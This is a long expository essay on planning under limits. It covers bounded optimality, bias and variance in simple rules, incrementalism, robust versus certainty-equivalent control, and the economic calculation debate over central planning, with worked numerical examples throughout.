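The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian kept the idea of an optimum but applied it to something else. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they ask which program a given machine should run. Let $L_M$ be all the programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(\ell, M, E)$ be how well the machine does in environment $E$ with program $\ell$. The *bounded-optimal* program is

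$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E).$$

Suppose a delivery robot has a slow processor. One program takes ten minutes to find the fastest route, which takes twenty minutes to drive. Another picks a reasonable route in a second, and the drive takes twenty-five minutes. The second program delivers the parcel sooner even though it chooses a slower route, so it is the better program for this robot.

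This approach avoids Pollock's problem of plans that agents can extend forever. Only finitely many programs fit in a machine's memory, so if each has a definite value, at least one is the best. The agent also doesn't have to calculate how long to calculate, because the designer has already decided that.

The designer's task is still hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. Bounded optimality still deals with limited computing power much better than with a wrong model, because the designer needs to know what environments the machine will face and how often. Simon's objection also applies here, since the designer may know as little about those environments as the house seller knows about future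 offers.

### Why less can predict better

Even an agent with unlimited computing power may have a reason to use a simple rule, if it has few data. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, sets out this argument, which grew out of work with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. It rests on a standard result in statistics for squared errors:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

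*Bias* is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample of data to another. A flexible model can fit almost any pattern, so its bias may be low, but it also fits the random noise in a small sample.

Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 1.5 and a variance of $2/n$ with $n$ observations, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of $20/n$. With four observations, the expected squared error, excluding noise, is 2.75 for the simple rule and 5 for the flexible model. The errors are equal at eight observations. With sixteen, the flexible model is better, with an error of 1.25 compared with about 2.4 for the simple rule.

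Brighton's example is a burglar in Baltimore County who committed fifteen burglaries from one home. One method predicts that the home lies at the average position of the crimes. The other gives every spot on the map a probability of being the home, using the finding that offenders commit fewer crimes the further they are from home. With all fifteen crimes, the probability model found the home almost exactly, while the average was about 1.5 kilometres out. Brighton then repeatedly drew smaller samples of the crimes, and the average did better when a sample had fewer than nine. Its bias was always high, but its predictions varied much less than the probability model's.

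The switch at nine crimes comes from a single offender and may not hold for others. But the underlying trade-off is general, and it gives an agent with little data a reason not to use an elaborate model to choose plans. Similarly, splitting money equally among assets has beaten optimised portfolios in some tests.

An advocate of global planning can answer that a good Bayesian would average over many models rather than trust one flexible model fitted to five burglaries. With so few data, the Bayesian's predictions would stay close to their starting beliefs. This answer holds if those beliefs are sensible. Brighton thinks nobody can supply the required probabilities for much of the natural and social world, so people should compare methods by how well they predict. That comparison requires new cases similar to the old ones, which a government deciding on a unique reform does not have.

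### The charge of inertia

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method would encourage inertia. He argued that it is adequate only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. A country with a failing policy or a new kind of problem needs more than small changes to what it already does.

Lindblom published a two-page reply the same year and a fuller one in 1979. *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) argued that a quick series of small steps can change more than a rare large one. A tax that rises by 3% a year doubles in about 24 years, which is a larger change than one 50% increase in a generation. Small steps also provoke less opposition, so they may be the only ones that pass in a system where many groups can block a proposal.

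A series of small steps can lead a long way if each is an improvement. This answers the complaint about speed but only part of the complaint about failing policies, because small steps do not help when every one of them makes matters worse and only a large one would work. For such cases, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed adding an occasional broad scan for distant options.

The argument remained inconclusive for decades, partly because Lindblom had stated his claims informally. Bendor's *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995) turned them into a mathematical model. In the model, attacking a problem repeatedly and having several people work on it both help, provided that policies in different areas do not conflict or conflict only in certain ways. With other realistic kinds of conflict, even these claims fail. The supposed advantage of searching close to existing policy has even less support,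 and is invalid in many plausible settings.

Small improvements can leave everyone worse off when they conflict. Suppose a transport agency and a housing agency each find one small improvement every month, which benefits the agency that makes it by 1. If each improvement harms the other agency by 0.5, both are better off by 5 after ten months. If it harms the other agency by 2, both are worse off by 10. In the second case, more attempts, or more people looking for improvements, would only speed up the damage.

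Local search involves a different trade-off, because agencies judge small changes more accurately than large ones but can gain more from large ones. Suppose an agency considers a random proposal and adopts it if it looks like an improvement. The agency correctly judges 90% of small changes, which gain or lose 1, but only 65% of large changes, which gain or lose 10.

| Share of proposals that are improvements | Average result, small changes | Average result, large changes |
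|---|---|---|
| Half | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| One in ten | 0 | −2.5 |

When half of all proposals are improvements, the agency should consider large changes even though it often misjudges them, because it can reject those that look bad and the large gains outweigh the mistakes. When only one proposal in ten is an improvement, large changes are dangerous. The case for local search thus depends on the quality of existing policy as well as on the agency's ability to judge proposals. Most distant options will be worse than a good policy, so it makes sense to stay close to one, but an agency whose current policy is bad may do better to look further away, which agrees with Dror's first condition.

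Bendor reassessed Lindblom's work in 2015 and found that its criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well. Since 1959, evidence had grown stronger that individual reasoning is limited and that conflicting preferences affect policy. Lindblom's advice on how to make policy had a more mixed record. The techniques that survived were often combined with optimisation, which his readers had associated with comprehensive planning. An agent can, for example, search only nearby options and pick the best of them.

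Clausen (2015) reports in *Jonathan Bendor* that Bendor now recommends using these techniques as a toolkit. One tool is searching near the status quo, because people judge radically different options badly. Another is copying what has worked elsewhere. In Bendor's hypothetical example, a hospital wants fewer patients to miss their appointments. It finds that reminders work better 24 hours ahead than 72, and adjusting their timing is a small change to existing practice. It also learns that some patients have no reliable childcare, and opens a drop-off nursery modelled on those in exercise clubs. The nursery is a large step for the hospital, but the clubs' experience gives it some evidence of how such a service works.

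## The case from robust control: choosing what works across nearby models

The arguments from limited reasoning apply to agents that cannot search every plan. In the 1970s, by contrast, control engineers could compute the best plan for the nominal model exactly for an important class of systems, but that plan sometimes failed when the model was slightly wrong. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe an optimal controller for a Trident submarine that made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results, and concluded that engineers would need common sense to modify what "pure" theory gave them.

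Robust control grew out of these failures. Its designers accept somewhat worse performance when the nominal model is exactly right, in return for protection when it is slightly wrong.

### Feedback and gain margin

A feedback controller repeatedly measures how far a system is from its target and pushes it back. Suppose a driver is $x$ metres from the centre of the lane and steers to remove a share $k$ of that distance. If the car responds $m$ times as strongly as the driver expects, the new distance is

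$$(1 - mk)\,x.$$

In the driver's nominal model, $m$ is 1, so with $k = 0.8$ each correction should remove 80% of the error. If the steering is actually twice as sensitive ($m = 2$), the car overshoots and ends up 60% as far from the centre on the other side, but it still settles after a few corrections. If $m$ is above 2.5, every correction leaves the car further from the centre than before. A gentler driver, with $k = 0.5$, is safe until $m$ reaches 4.

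The *gain margin* is how far the effect of a controller's pushes can differ in strength from what was expected before the system becomes unstable. Engineers had some reason to expect optimal controllers to have large margins. Safonov and Fan report that P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, proved in 1975 that an optimal controller for a linear system keeps it stable as long as its pushes have at least half the expected effect. But Wong's controller could observe the whole state of the system.

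### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Most controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements. In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle showed by a counterexample that such a controller has no guaranteed margin at all. The system is

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + mu + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ make up the state, the dots mean rates of change, $u$ is the push and $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$. The controller receives only $y$, which includes measurement noise $v$ of intensity 1. The designer wants it to minimise the average of $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a higher $q$ gives deviations more weight relative to effort. The designer believes that $m = 1$.

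The optimal controller predicts the measurement from the model, then corrects its estimates of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $d$ times the difference between the actual and predicted measurement. It pushes against the sum of the two estimates with strength $f$. The optimal values are

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}.$$

If the true gain is $m$, the system can be stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

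$$1 + (1 - m)df, \qquad d + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)df.$$

With $q = \sigma = 1$, both $f$ and $d$ are about 4.24, so $m$ must lie between about 0.875 and 1.056. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the complete test for stability raises the lower limit to about 0.921. The margins shrink as $q$ and $\sigma$ increase:

| $q$ and $\sigma$ | Largest safe increase in the effect of a push | Largest safe decrease |
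|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 2.7% |

In the last row, the optimal controller fails if its pushes are 0.1% stronger than the designer assumed. A high $q$ makes the controller react forcefully to small estimated deviations, and a high $\sigma$ makes it revise its estimates sharply after each measurement. If a push has more effect than the model predicts, the controller treats the extra movement as an outside disturbance and pushes against it too.

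Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, study a version of this example and admit that it is contrived, but they note that similar problems occur in systems that respond strongly to pushes in some directions and weakly in others. They also show that a controller that acts at intervals, instead of continuously, may have almost no margin even when it observes the whole state. The example shows that being optimal for the nominal model guarantees nothing about a model very close to it, so a designer has to check, although it doesn't show that optimal controllers are usually fragile.

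### Bounding the error, then preparing for the worst

An engineer can build the possible model error into the design problem instead of checking a finished design against it. The main tool is the *small-gain theorem*, by which a loop made of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. A part's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify any signal. For example, when a microphone is near its loudspeaker, the echoes die away if each trip round the loop returns a sound at 80% of its strength, but grow into a squeal if it returns at 110%.

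To use the theorem, the engineer treats the model's error as one part of the loop. Suppose a heating system removes half of any temperature deviation each minute. A steady disturbance of one degree a minute would leave the room two degrees from its target, since $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and no other disturbance of that size does worse. The system therefore has a gain of 2. Now suppose the nominal model is wrong by $\delta$, so the true rule is

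$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + \delta x_t.$$

The theorem guarantees stability if $2|\delta| < 1$, so the heating system can tolerate any error smaller than 0.5 in either direction.

In fact the room is stable whenever $\delta$ is between −1.5 and 0.5. The theorem is too strict about negative errors because it uses only the size of the error, not its sign. Umenberger and Schön (2019) use the same condition in the design method of *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* and identify it as the reason their design is conservative. The advantage of the condition is that the engineer needs to know very little about the error beyond a limit on its size.

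H-infinity design, which began with work by George Zames in 1981, uses this to choose controllers. It is named after a mathematical measure of the largest gain. The designer sets a bound on the model's error, then looks for the controller with the best worst-case performance within that bound. If the heating system removed 80% of each deviation instead of half, its gain would fall from 2 to 1.25, and it could tolerate errors up to 0.8. The more forceful controller is more robust here because the heating engineer is unsure how the room behaves by itself. In the driving example, the gentler driver was safer because the uncertainty was about how strongly the car would respond to steering.

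Some systems are fragile under any controller. Lee and colleagues discuss systems that first move the wrong way when pushed, as the back of a trailer does when a driver starts to reverse round a corner. Fixing the hardest of these may require changing the system itself, for instance by moving a sensor.

### Robust choice without a machine

Economists adapted the method for decisions under uncertainty. In Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier criterion*, the agent has a nominal model $q$, which gives a probability to each state $s$ of the world. To evaluate a plan $f$, it considers every other set of probabilities $p$, and charges a penalty for departing from $q$:

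$$V(f) = \min_p \left\{ \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \lambda R(p \,\|\, q) \right\}.$$

The relative entropy $R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$. It is zero when they are the same, and larger when data would quickly tell them apart. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the nominal model, so a low $\lambda$ represents a strong fear that the model is wrong. The minimum has a simple formula:

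$$V(f) = -\lambda \ln \sum_s q(s)\,e^{-u(f(s))/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a plan pays 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 50 otherwise, while a safe alternative pays 5.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the loss in the least favourable model | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5% | 7 |
| 100 | 8.8% | 5.97 |
| 10 | 95.5% | −20.5 |

An agent with $\lambda = 100$ still takes the risky plan. With these probabilities the plan's average payoff would be about 4.75, and the penalty adds 1.22, for a total of about 5.97, which is more than the safe 5. An agent with $\lambda = 10$ takes the safe 5. The choice switches at a $\lambda$ of about 59.

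The choice of $\lambda$ therefore matters a great deal, and the agent needs a way to set it. Hansen and Sargent suggest considering only models that the available data cannot easily distinguish from the nominal one. Ten past cases with one loss would be enough to dismiss a model in which losses happen 95.5% of the time, so setting $\lambda = 10$ would make the agent far too pessimistic. Separating a loss rate of 8.8% from one of 5% would take a few hundred cases. For a decision unlike any before, the agent has no such data and must use judgement. In info-gap theory, a related approach, the agent instead compares options by how large an error each can withstand.

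The criterion so far starts from a single model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend it to an agent that has a set $Q$ of models and fears that none of them is right:

$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q}\,\min_p \left\{ \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \lambda R(p \,\|\, q) \right\}.$$

They derive the more general rule behind this one from axioms about an agent's preferences. The agent regards ranking one plan above another as safe when every model in $Q$ supports that ranking, even after allowing for errors. This leaves many pairs of plans undecided, and the agent settles those cautiously.

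The extension treats ambiguity and misspecification separately. Suppose a second expert puts the probability of the loss at 8% instead of 5%. An agent that trusts one of the experts to be right, but does not know which, values the risky plan at 5.2, its average under the more pessimistic model, and so prefers it to the safe 5. An agent that has both models and $\lambda = 100$ values the plan at only 3.6 and refuses it. With the first expert's model alone, the same $\lambda$ gave 5.97 and the agent accepted. In this case, the agent refuses the plan only when the experts disagree and it also fears misspecification.

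### Robust does not always mean cautious

It is tempting to conclude that an agent with an unreliable model should take smaller steps. The best-known argument for this in economics is William Brainard's, from 1967. Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by 1, and each unit of its policy raises output by $b$, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A bank that trusts its best estimate sets the policy at $u = 1$. A bank that minimises the expected squared miss sets

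$$u = \frac{E[b]}{E[b]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8.$$

The smaller move reduces the expected squared miss from 0.25 to 0.20. On average it falls a little short of the target, but it also reduces the error caused by uncertainty about the policy's effect. The cautious controller in dual control adds the variance to the denominator for the same reason.

Brainard's bank knows the mean and variance of $b$, so it can calculate expected values. A robust bank might know only that $b$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. If it minimises the largest possible miss, in this example it sets $u = 1$, with none of the caution of Brainard's bank. It then misses by at most 0.5 in either direction, whereas a setting of 0.8 could miss by 0.6.

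Uncertainty can also call for a larger move. Suppose the bank knows the effect of its policy, but is unsure how much of this year's gap in output will persist. It faces a gap of 1 and removes $u$ of it, and whatever remains is multiplied by $a$ next year. If the loss is the square of next year's gap plus the square of the policy, the best choice is

$$u = \frac{E[a^2]}{E[a^2] + 1}.$$

If $a$ is known to be 1, the bank removes half the gap. If $a$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it removes 56%, because a gap that might grow is worth reducing early. In 2002, the economist Ulf Söderström found that uncertainty about the persistence of inflation can make the best monetary policy more aggressive. The same year, Marc Giannoni found that a robust central bank would typically respond more strongly to inflation and output than one that trusted its model. *Seventy Years of Identifying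 the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes Brainard's caution and the aggressiveness of robust control as opposite adjustments to the same nominal response. Which adjustment applies depends on what the policy maker takes as known, but neither reverses the direction of the policy.

Robust choice leads to local optimisation when the present situation is well understood and stable, as it is for the café owner. It does not when the situation is getting worse at an unknown rate, because the effects of doing little are then uncertain too.

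Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example of this kind. A deviation $x$ grows by 5% at each step if nobody intervenes, but the designer estimates only 1% from data. The penalty at each step is the square of the deviation plus 1,000 times the square of the push. The optimal controller for the 1% estimate pushes back by 4.24% of the deviation at each step. The deviation still grows by about 0.8% a step, so the total penalty grows without limit. A designer who allowed for faster growth would have pushed harder and kept the system stable.

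### When trusting the nominal model works better

The strongest result against robust design comes from the same kind of problem. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied *certainty equivalence*, which means acting as if the nominal model were true. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the model error, and let the excess cost be a controller's cost on the true system minus that of the best controller for that system. An earlier robust design by Sarah Dean and colleagues guaranteed an excess cost of at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. Mania and colleagues proved that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, the excess cost of the certainty-equivalent controller is at most another constant times $\varepsilon^2$.

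The square arises because costs are nearly flat around the best choice, like the bottom of a bowl. In the example from Fujinami and colleagues, let $K$ be the share of the deviation that the controller pushes back at each step. The best value is about 0.106, and with random disturbances of variance 1 the excess cost is

$$\frac{1112\,(K - 0.106)^2}{1 - (1.05 - K)^2}.$$

A small error in the model causes a roughly proportional error in $K$, and the numerator squares it. But if $K$ falls towards 0.05, the denominator approaches zero and the cost grows without limit. The formula gives these excess costs for a designer who trusts the estimate, as a percentage of the lowest possible cost:

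| Error in the estimated growth factor | Estimate too low | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 26% | 7% |
| 0.03 | 193% | 14% |
| 0.04 | Unlimited | 21% |

This explains the crossover between the two approaches. Suppose a robust designer allows for an error of 0.04 by adding it to the estimate. If the estimate was too low by 0.04, the allowance reduces the cost from unlimited to the lowest possible. If the estimate was right, the allowance raises the cost by 21%. With more data, the designer can reduce the allowance to 0.01 and the increase falls to about 2%, but by then trusting the estimate is also fairly safe.

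Mania and colleagues stress that the error must be much smaller for their guarantee than for the robust one. No single threshold works for every system. If the true effect of a push is tiny and the estimate is zero, the designer's model describes a system that nobody can control, however small the error. Their theorem is consistent with Doyle's counterexample because the tolerable error depends on the system, and for Doyle's it can be almost zero.

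A typical estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ experiments, so Mania and colleagues' result makes the excess cost fall as $1/N$. Reducing it tenfold takes ten times the data, compared with a hundred times under the earlier robust bound. Both results are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that robust control has to improve more slowly. Fujinami and colleagues proved in 2025 that a robust controller can also achieve $1/N$. Ignoring constants, the robust controller's bound is still larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. They conjecture that some gap is unavoidable but have not proved it.

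They also tested a third method, *domain randomization*, which picks the controller with the lowest average cost over a range of plausible models. This is close to what advocates of global planning recommend. In 500 simulated runs on a system with three variables, the robust and averaging controllers both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. As data accumulated, the averaging controller caught up with certainty equivalence while the robust one lagged behind. Averaging also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce.

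Much of the protection people want from robust control may come from averaging over the right models with the right losses. If instability carries an infinite loss, a controller that fails in even a small share of the plausible models has an infinite average loss, so averaging rules it out. But when data are scarce, Fujinami and colleagues could prove an advantage only for the robust controller, and their evidence for averaging in that range comes from simulations.

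Umenberger and Schön combine the approaches differently, choosing the controller that is best for the nominal model among those that stabilise every plausible one. With an estimate of 1.01 and a plausible range up to 1.05, the controller would have to push back by more than 5%, which rules out the nominal choice of 4.24%. Once the range is narrow enough, the nominal choice stabilises every plausible model, so the designer uses it. Mania and colleagues use this to explain why one of Dean's methods, which guaranteed only stability, did better than her more demanding one when errors were small. But stability is a weak guarantee, since a controller that pushed back by 5.1% would keep the example stable at 16 times the lowest possible cost.

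*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) gives an explicit limit on the model's error. Within that limit, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilises the true system, with an excess cost proportional to the squared error. For nonlinear systems, *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) proves a related guarantee for receding-horizon control, in which the controller replans at every step. Under this guarantee, costs shrink over time except for an amount that depends on the model's prediction errors and on changes in its estimates.

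In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) assume that the designer knows how the system works but not the probabilities of the disturbances. The excess cost of preparing for the worst grows at most in proportion to the designer's allowance for error when this allowance is small, and at most with its square when it is larger. Keeping the excess cost low may still take a lot of data. The number of samples their proof requires grows as $1/\epsilon^d$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable excess and $d$ counts all the separate disturbances over the whole period. With ten disturbances, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the requirement by about a thousand.

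Lee and colleagues show that fragile systems are also hard to learn to control. Their theorem gives a minimum gap from optimal performance for any method that turns a fixed set of data into a controller of the kind they study. With enough data, certainty equivalence approaches the best possible rate of improvement. But in their version of Doyle's example, when measurements are 100 times less noisy and the penalty on control effort is 100 times smaller, reaching the same performance gap takes about 1,000 times as much data. The best controller then reacts so forcefully that tiny errors in the model matter. Robust design can keep such a system stable while data are scarce, but it can't replace the missing information.

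The results in favour of certainty equivalence also all assume that the model has the right structure. Lee and colleagues consider an engineer who fixes one part of a push's effect at slightly the wrong value and estimates only the rest. The resulting controller always performs worse than the optimal one, however much data the engineer collects, and in a fragile system the gap can be very large. A robust designer avoids this only if the range of models includes the true one. The economists Andrew Levin and John Williams made this objection to robust monetary policy in 2003. They noted that most studies had designed rules for economies close to a single reference model, although real policy makers face much greater uncertainty, and warned that "the robustness of such rules may be somewhat illusory".

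## The case from dispersed knowledge: critiques of central planning

A robust design protects the agent only if its range of models includes the true one. Critics of central planning argue that no planner could put together such a range for a whole economy, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. Their argument grew out of the socialist calculation debate, a dispute among economists that began in 1920.

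### Choosing without prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that a state that owned all the means of production could not tell which methods of production were wasteful. One of his examples was a new railway. Suppose a tunnel needs 500 tonnes of steel and 100,000 hours of labour, while a route round the mountain needs 200 tonnes and 160,000 hours. The tunnel saves 60,000 hours but uses 300 more tonnes, so it is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 200 hours of labour. A private builder can compare the wage with the price of steel, which reflects what other buyers would pay for it. A state that owns all the steel and never sells it has no such price to use in the comparison.

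The argument concerns steel, machines and land, which firms in a market economy buy from one another. It does not apply to bread or shoes, which a socialist state could still sell to the public. Planners could rely on the old prices for a while, but these would go out of date. In a later passage, available on Econlib, Mises asks what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each good and tell state-owned firms to produce at the lowest cost and to expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as its price. It would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

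Suppose that at a price of $p$, users want $120 - 8p$ units of coal and the mines supply $4p$, so the two match at a price of 10. The board doesn't know either formula and starts at 6, where users want 72 units but the mines supply only 24. If it raises the price by 1 for every 16 units of shortage, it moves to 9, then 9.75, then 9.94.

Lange's board plans for the whole economy in small steps that it corrects as it goes, and its main difficulty is keeping up with change. Suppose demand grows so that the right price of coal rises by 1 every month. A board that adjusts monthly will find its price about 1.3 too low each time, but one that adjusts yearly will find it 16 too low. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, so he considered rapid adjustment the main problem. He also pointed out that firms with the same equipment can have very different costs, and that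 keeping costs down takes constant effort. A board that orders managers to produce at the lowest cost therefore has no easy way to check whether they have.

### What prices carry

Hayek accepted that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. He was also willing to suppose that a group of experts could hold the best scientific knowledge. But he thought no central office could hold the knowledge of particular times and places.

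Hayek's main example of how people coordinate without a central planner is a shortage of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, so its users buy less or switch to substitutes. The users of those substitutes then adjust too. Hardly any of these people need to know about the mine. They need only the price, which reflects how scarce tin has become compared with other things. Hayek expected them to move in the right direction, though not all to adjust perfectly.

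People who cite this argument against planning may be making any of three claims:

- The computation is too large for anyone to finish in time.
- The data are too scattered, detailed or short-lived for anyone to collect.
- Some of the data do not exist until people act.

Faster computers help with the first problem, and better records and sensors may help with the second. The third would remain even with unlimited computing power and a perfect record of the present.

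### Is the computation too large?

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed an early form of *linear programming*, which finds the best plan when every relation is a straight line. If $x_j$ is the output of good $j$, $c_j$ the value of each unit, $a_{ij}$ the amount of resource $i$ that each unit needs, and $b_i$ the amount available, the planner's problem is

$$\max \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} x_j \le b_i, \quad x_j \ge 0.$$

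Suppose a workshop has 100 metres of cloth and 80 hours of labour. A coat takes two metres and an hour and is worth 5. A shirt takes one metre and an hour and is worth 3. The best plan is 20 coats and 60 shirts, worth 280. One more metre of cloth would let the workshop replace a shirt with a coat and gain 2, so the *shadow price* of cloth is 2. The shadow price of an hour is 1.

Shadow prices are an answer to Mises, because the planner gets them from the calculation without a market in cloth. Hayek agreed that even a single mind with all the data would need figures like these. But the planner can calculate them only after knowing the value of every $a$, $b$ and $c$.

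Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long the calculation would take for the Soviet economy. The best guarantee he cites for the number of arithmetic steps, with $n$ variables, $m$ constraints and an acceptable error of $\epsilon$, is proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

When $m$ and $n$ grow together, computing time increases as $n^{3.5}$. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is a different good from a coat in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and even under the one-second assumption the calculation would take about a thousand years.

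Accepting a rougher plan barely helps, since raising the acceptable error from 1% to 10% only halves the bound. Calculating only the prices and letting firms do the rest doesn't help either, because no known method finds the prices faster than the plan can be found.

The estimate depends heavily on the exponent, however. Starting from one second for 12 million variables, a thousand times as many would take:

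| Steps grow in proportion to | Time for 12 billion variables |
|---|---|
| $n$ | 17 minutes |
| $n^2$ | 12 days |
| $n^{2.5}$ | 1 year |
| $n^3$ | 32 years |
| $n^{3.5}$ | 1,000 years |

In 2019, the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved a bound of about $n^{2.37}$. At that rate the calculation would take around five months, but the method relies on matrix multiplication techniques that are impractical at realistic sizes. Shalizi's formula also covers the worst case. He concludes that planners could not split an economy into separate problems, since every industry needs labour. But a shoe factory uses only a tiny share of the 12 million products, so most of the numbers $a_{ij}$ are zero, and good software saves a great deal of work by skipping them.

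Computers and software have also improved. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Another gain of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about 12 minutes. But if the plan also needs dates, and the number of variables grows a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, the time is multiplied by $10^{21}$. The size of the computation is therefore a reason to doubt very detailed plans, but not a permanent barrier to planning.

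### What the algorithm of November 2026 changes

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming that one of its AI models had found. Mathematicians already had methods whose steps grow only as a polynomial, such as $n^3$, in the size of the problem. However, Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the guarantee for those methods allowed more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, which means that the polynomial limit on its arithmetic steps does not depend on the number of digits. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that it answers the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of open problems.

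This settles an important theoretical question but makes little difference to the debate about planning. The length of the numbers was never the obstacle for a ministry that knows its steel output to three or four digits. The difficulty Shalizi identified was the number of variables, and with $n$ variables a strongly polynomial algorithm could still need $n^{10}$ steps. The new algorithm also needs the same data as any other.

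Another result released that day concerns the simplex method, a different method of linear programming. The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. Because the solid has no dents, this local search can't get stuck at a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) still called this the central open problem of its area in February. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that the conjecture is false. On some solids, even the shortest route along the edges between two corners can therefore be very long. Huiberts thinks the practical relevance is limited. The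 smallest solid constructed in the disproof has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and working software doesn't keep strictly to the edges.

All this assumes that the economy is linear, meaning that the ten-thousandth pair of shoes costs as much to make as the first. Shalizi's counterexample is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs fuel and a crew however few passengers it carries. A planner cannot average a plan that includes the flight with one that does not, because half a flight is useless. Fixed costs like this are common, as in the big push, and no general method handles them efficiently. They are not an argument for markets, because they also undermine the standard proofs that markets reach the best outcome.

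A planner also has to choose the values $c_j$. A firm can use the prices its products sell for, but someone planning for a whole country must decide the relative values of millions of goods, such as how many towels are worth a winter coat. Kantorovich avoided this question by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, say three coats to every towel, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. Shalizi doubts that a dictator or voters in a democracy could meaningfully make so many choices.

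### Can anyone collect the data?

Hayek objected that official statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter to a decision. Suppose a ministry records that the country has 1,000 tonnes of bolts and needs 1,000 tonnes. If it has 600 tonnes of small bolts and 400 of large ones, but needs 300 of small and 700 of large, factories will be 300 tonnes short of large bolts even though the totals match. The ministry could count each size separately, but location, quality and delivery date might matter too.

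People may also lie to planners. A manager whose factory can make 100 machines has a reason to report 80 and receive an easy target. If every manager does this, the economy loses a fifth of its output while meeting every target. Shalizi points out that planners can allow for random errors in the data but have no good mathematical way to deal with deliberate ones.

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes a well-known case of a plan that left too much out. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to manage forests for a steady yield of timber. In one survey, assistants marked every tree in a sample plot with a nail, using a different colour for each size of tree, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were. Foresters then began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of a single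 species, often Norway spruce, that were easier to count, fell and sell.

The first rotation took about 80 years to mature and grew very well in many places, partly because it drew on the soil the old forest had built up. The second did much worse, and Scott quotes a forester's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20% to 30%. Villagers had also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the foresters' tables had never included.

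Scott's case is stronger as evidence against simplified models than as evidence for local knowledge. The villagers knew what they took from the forest besides timber, but there is little reason to think they could have predicted the decline of the second rotation. A small trial plot would not have revealed the decline either, because it would have looked successful for most of a century. The decline between generations of spruce also does not prove that mixed woodland would have produced more timber.

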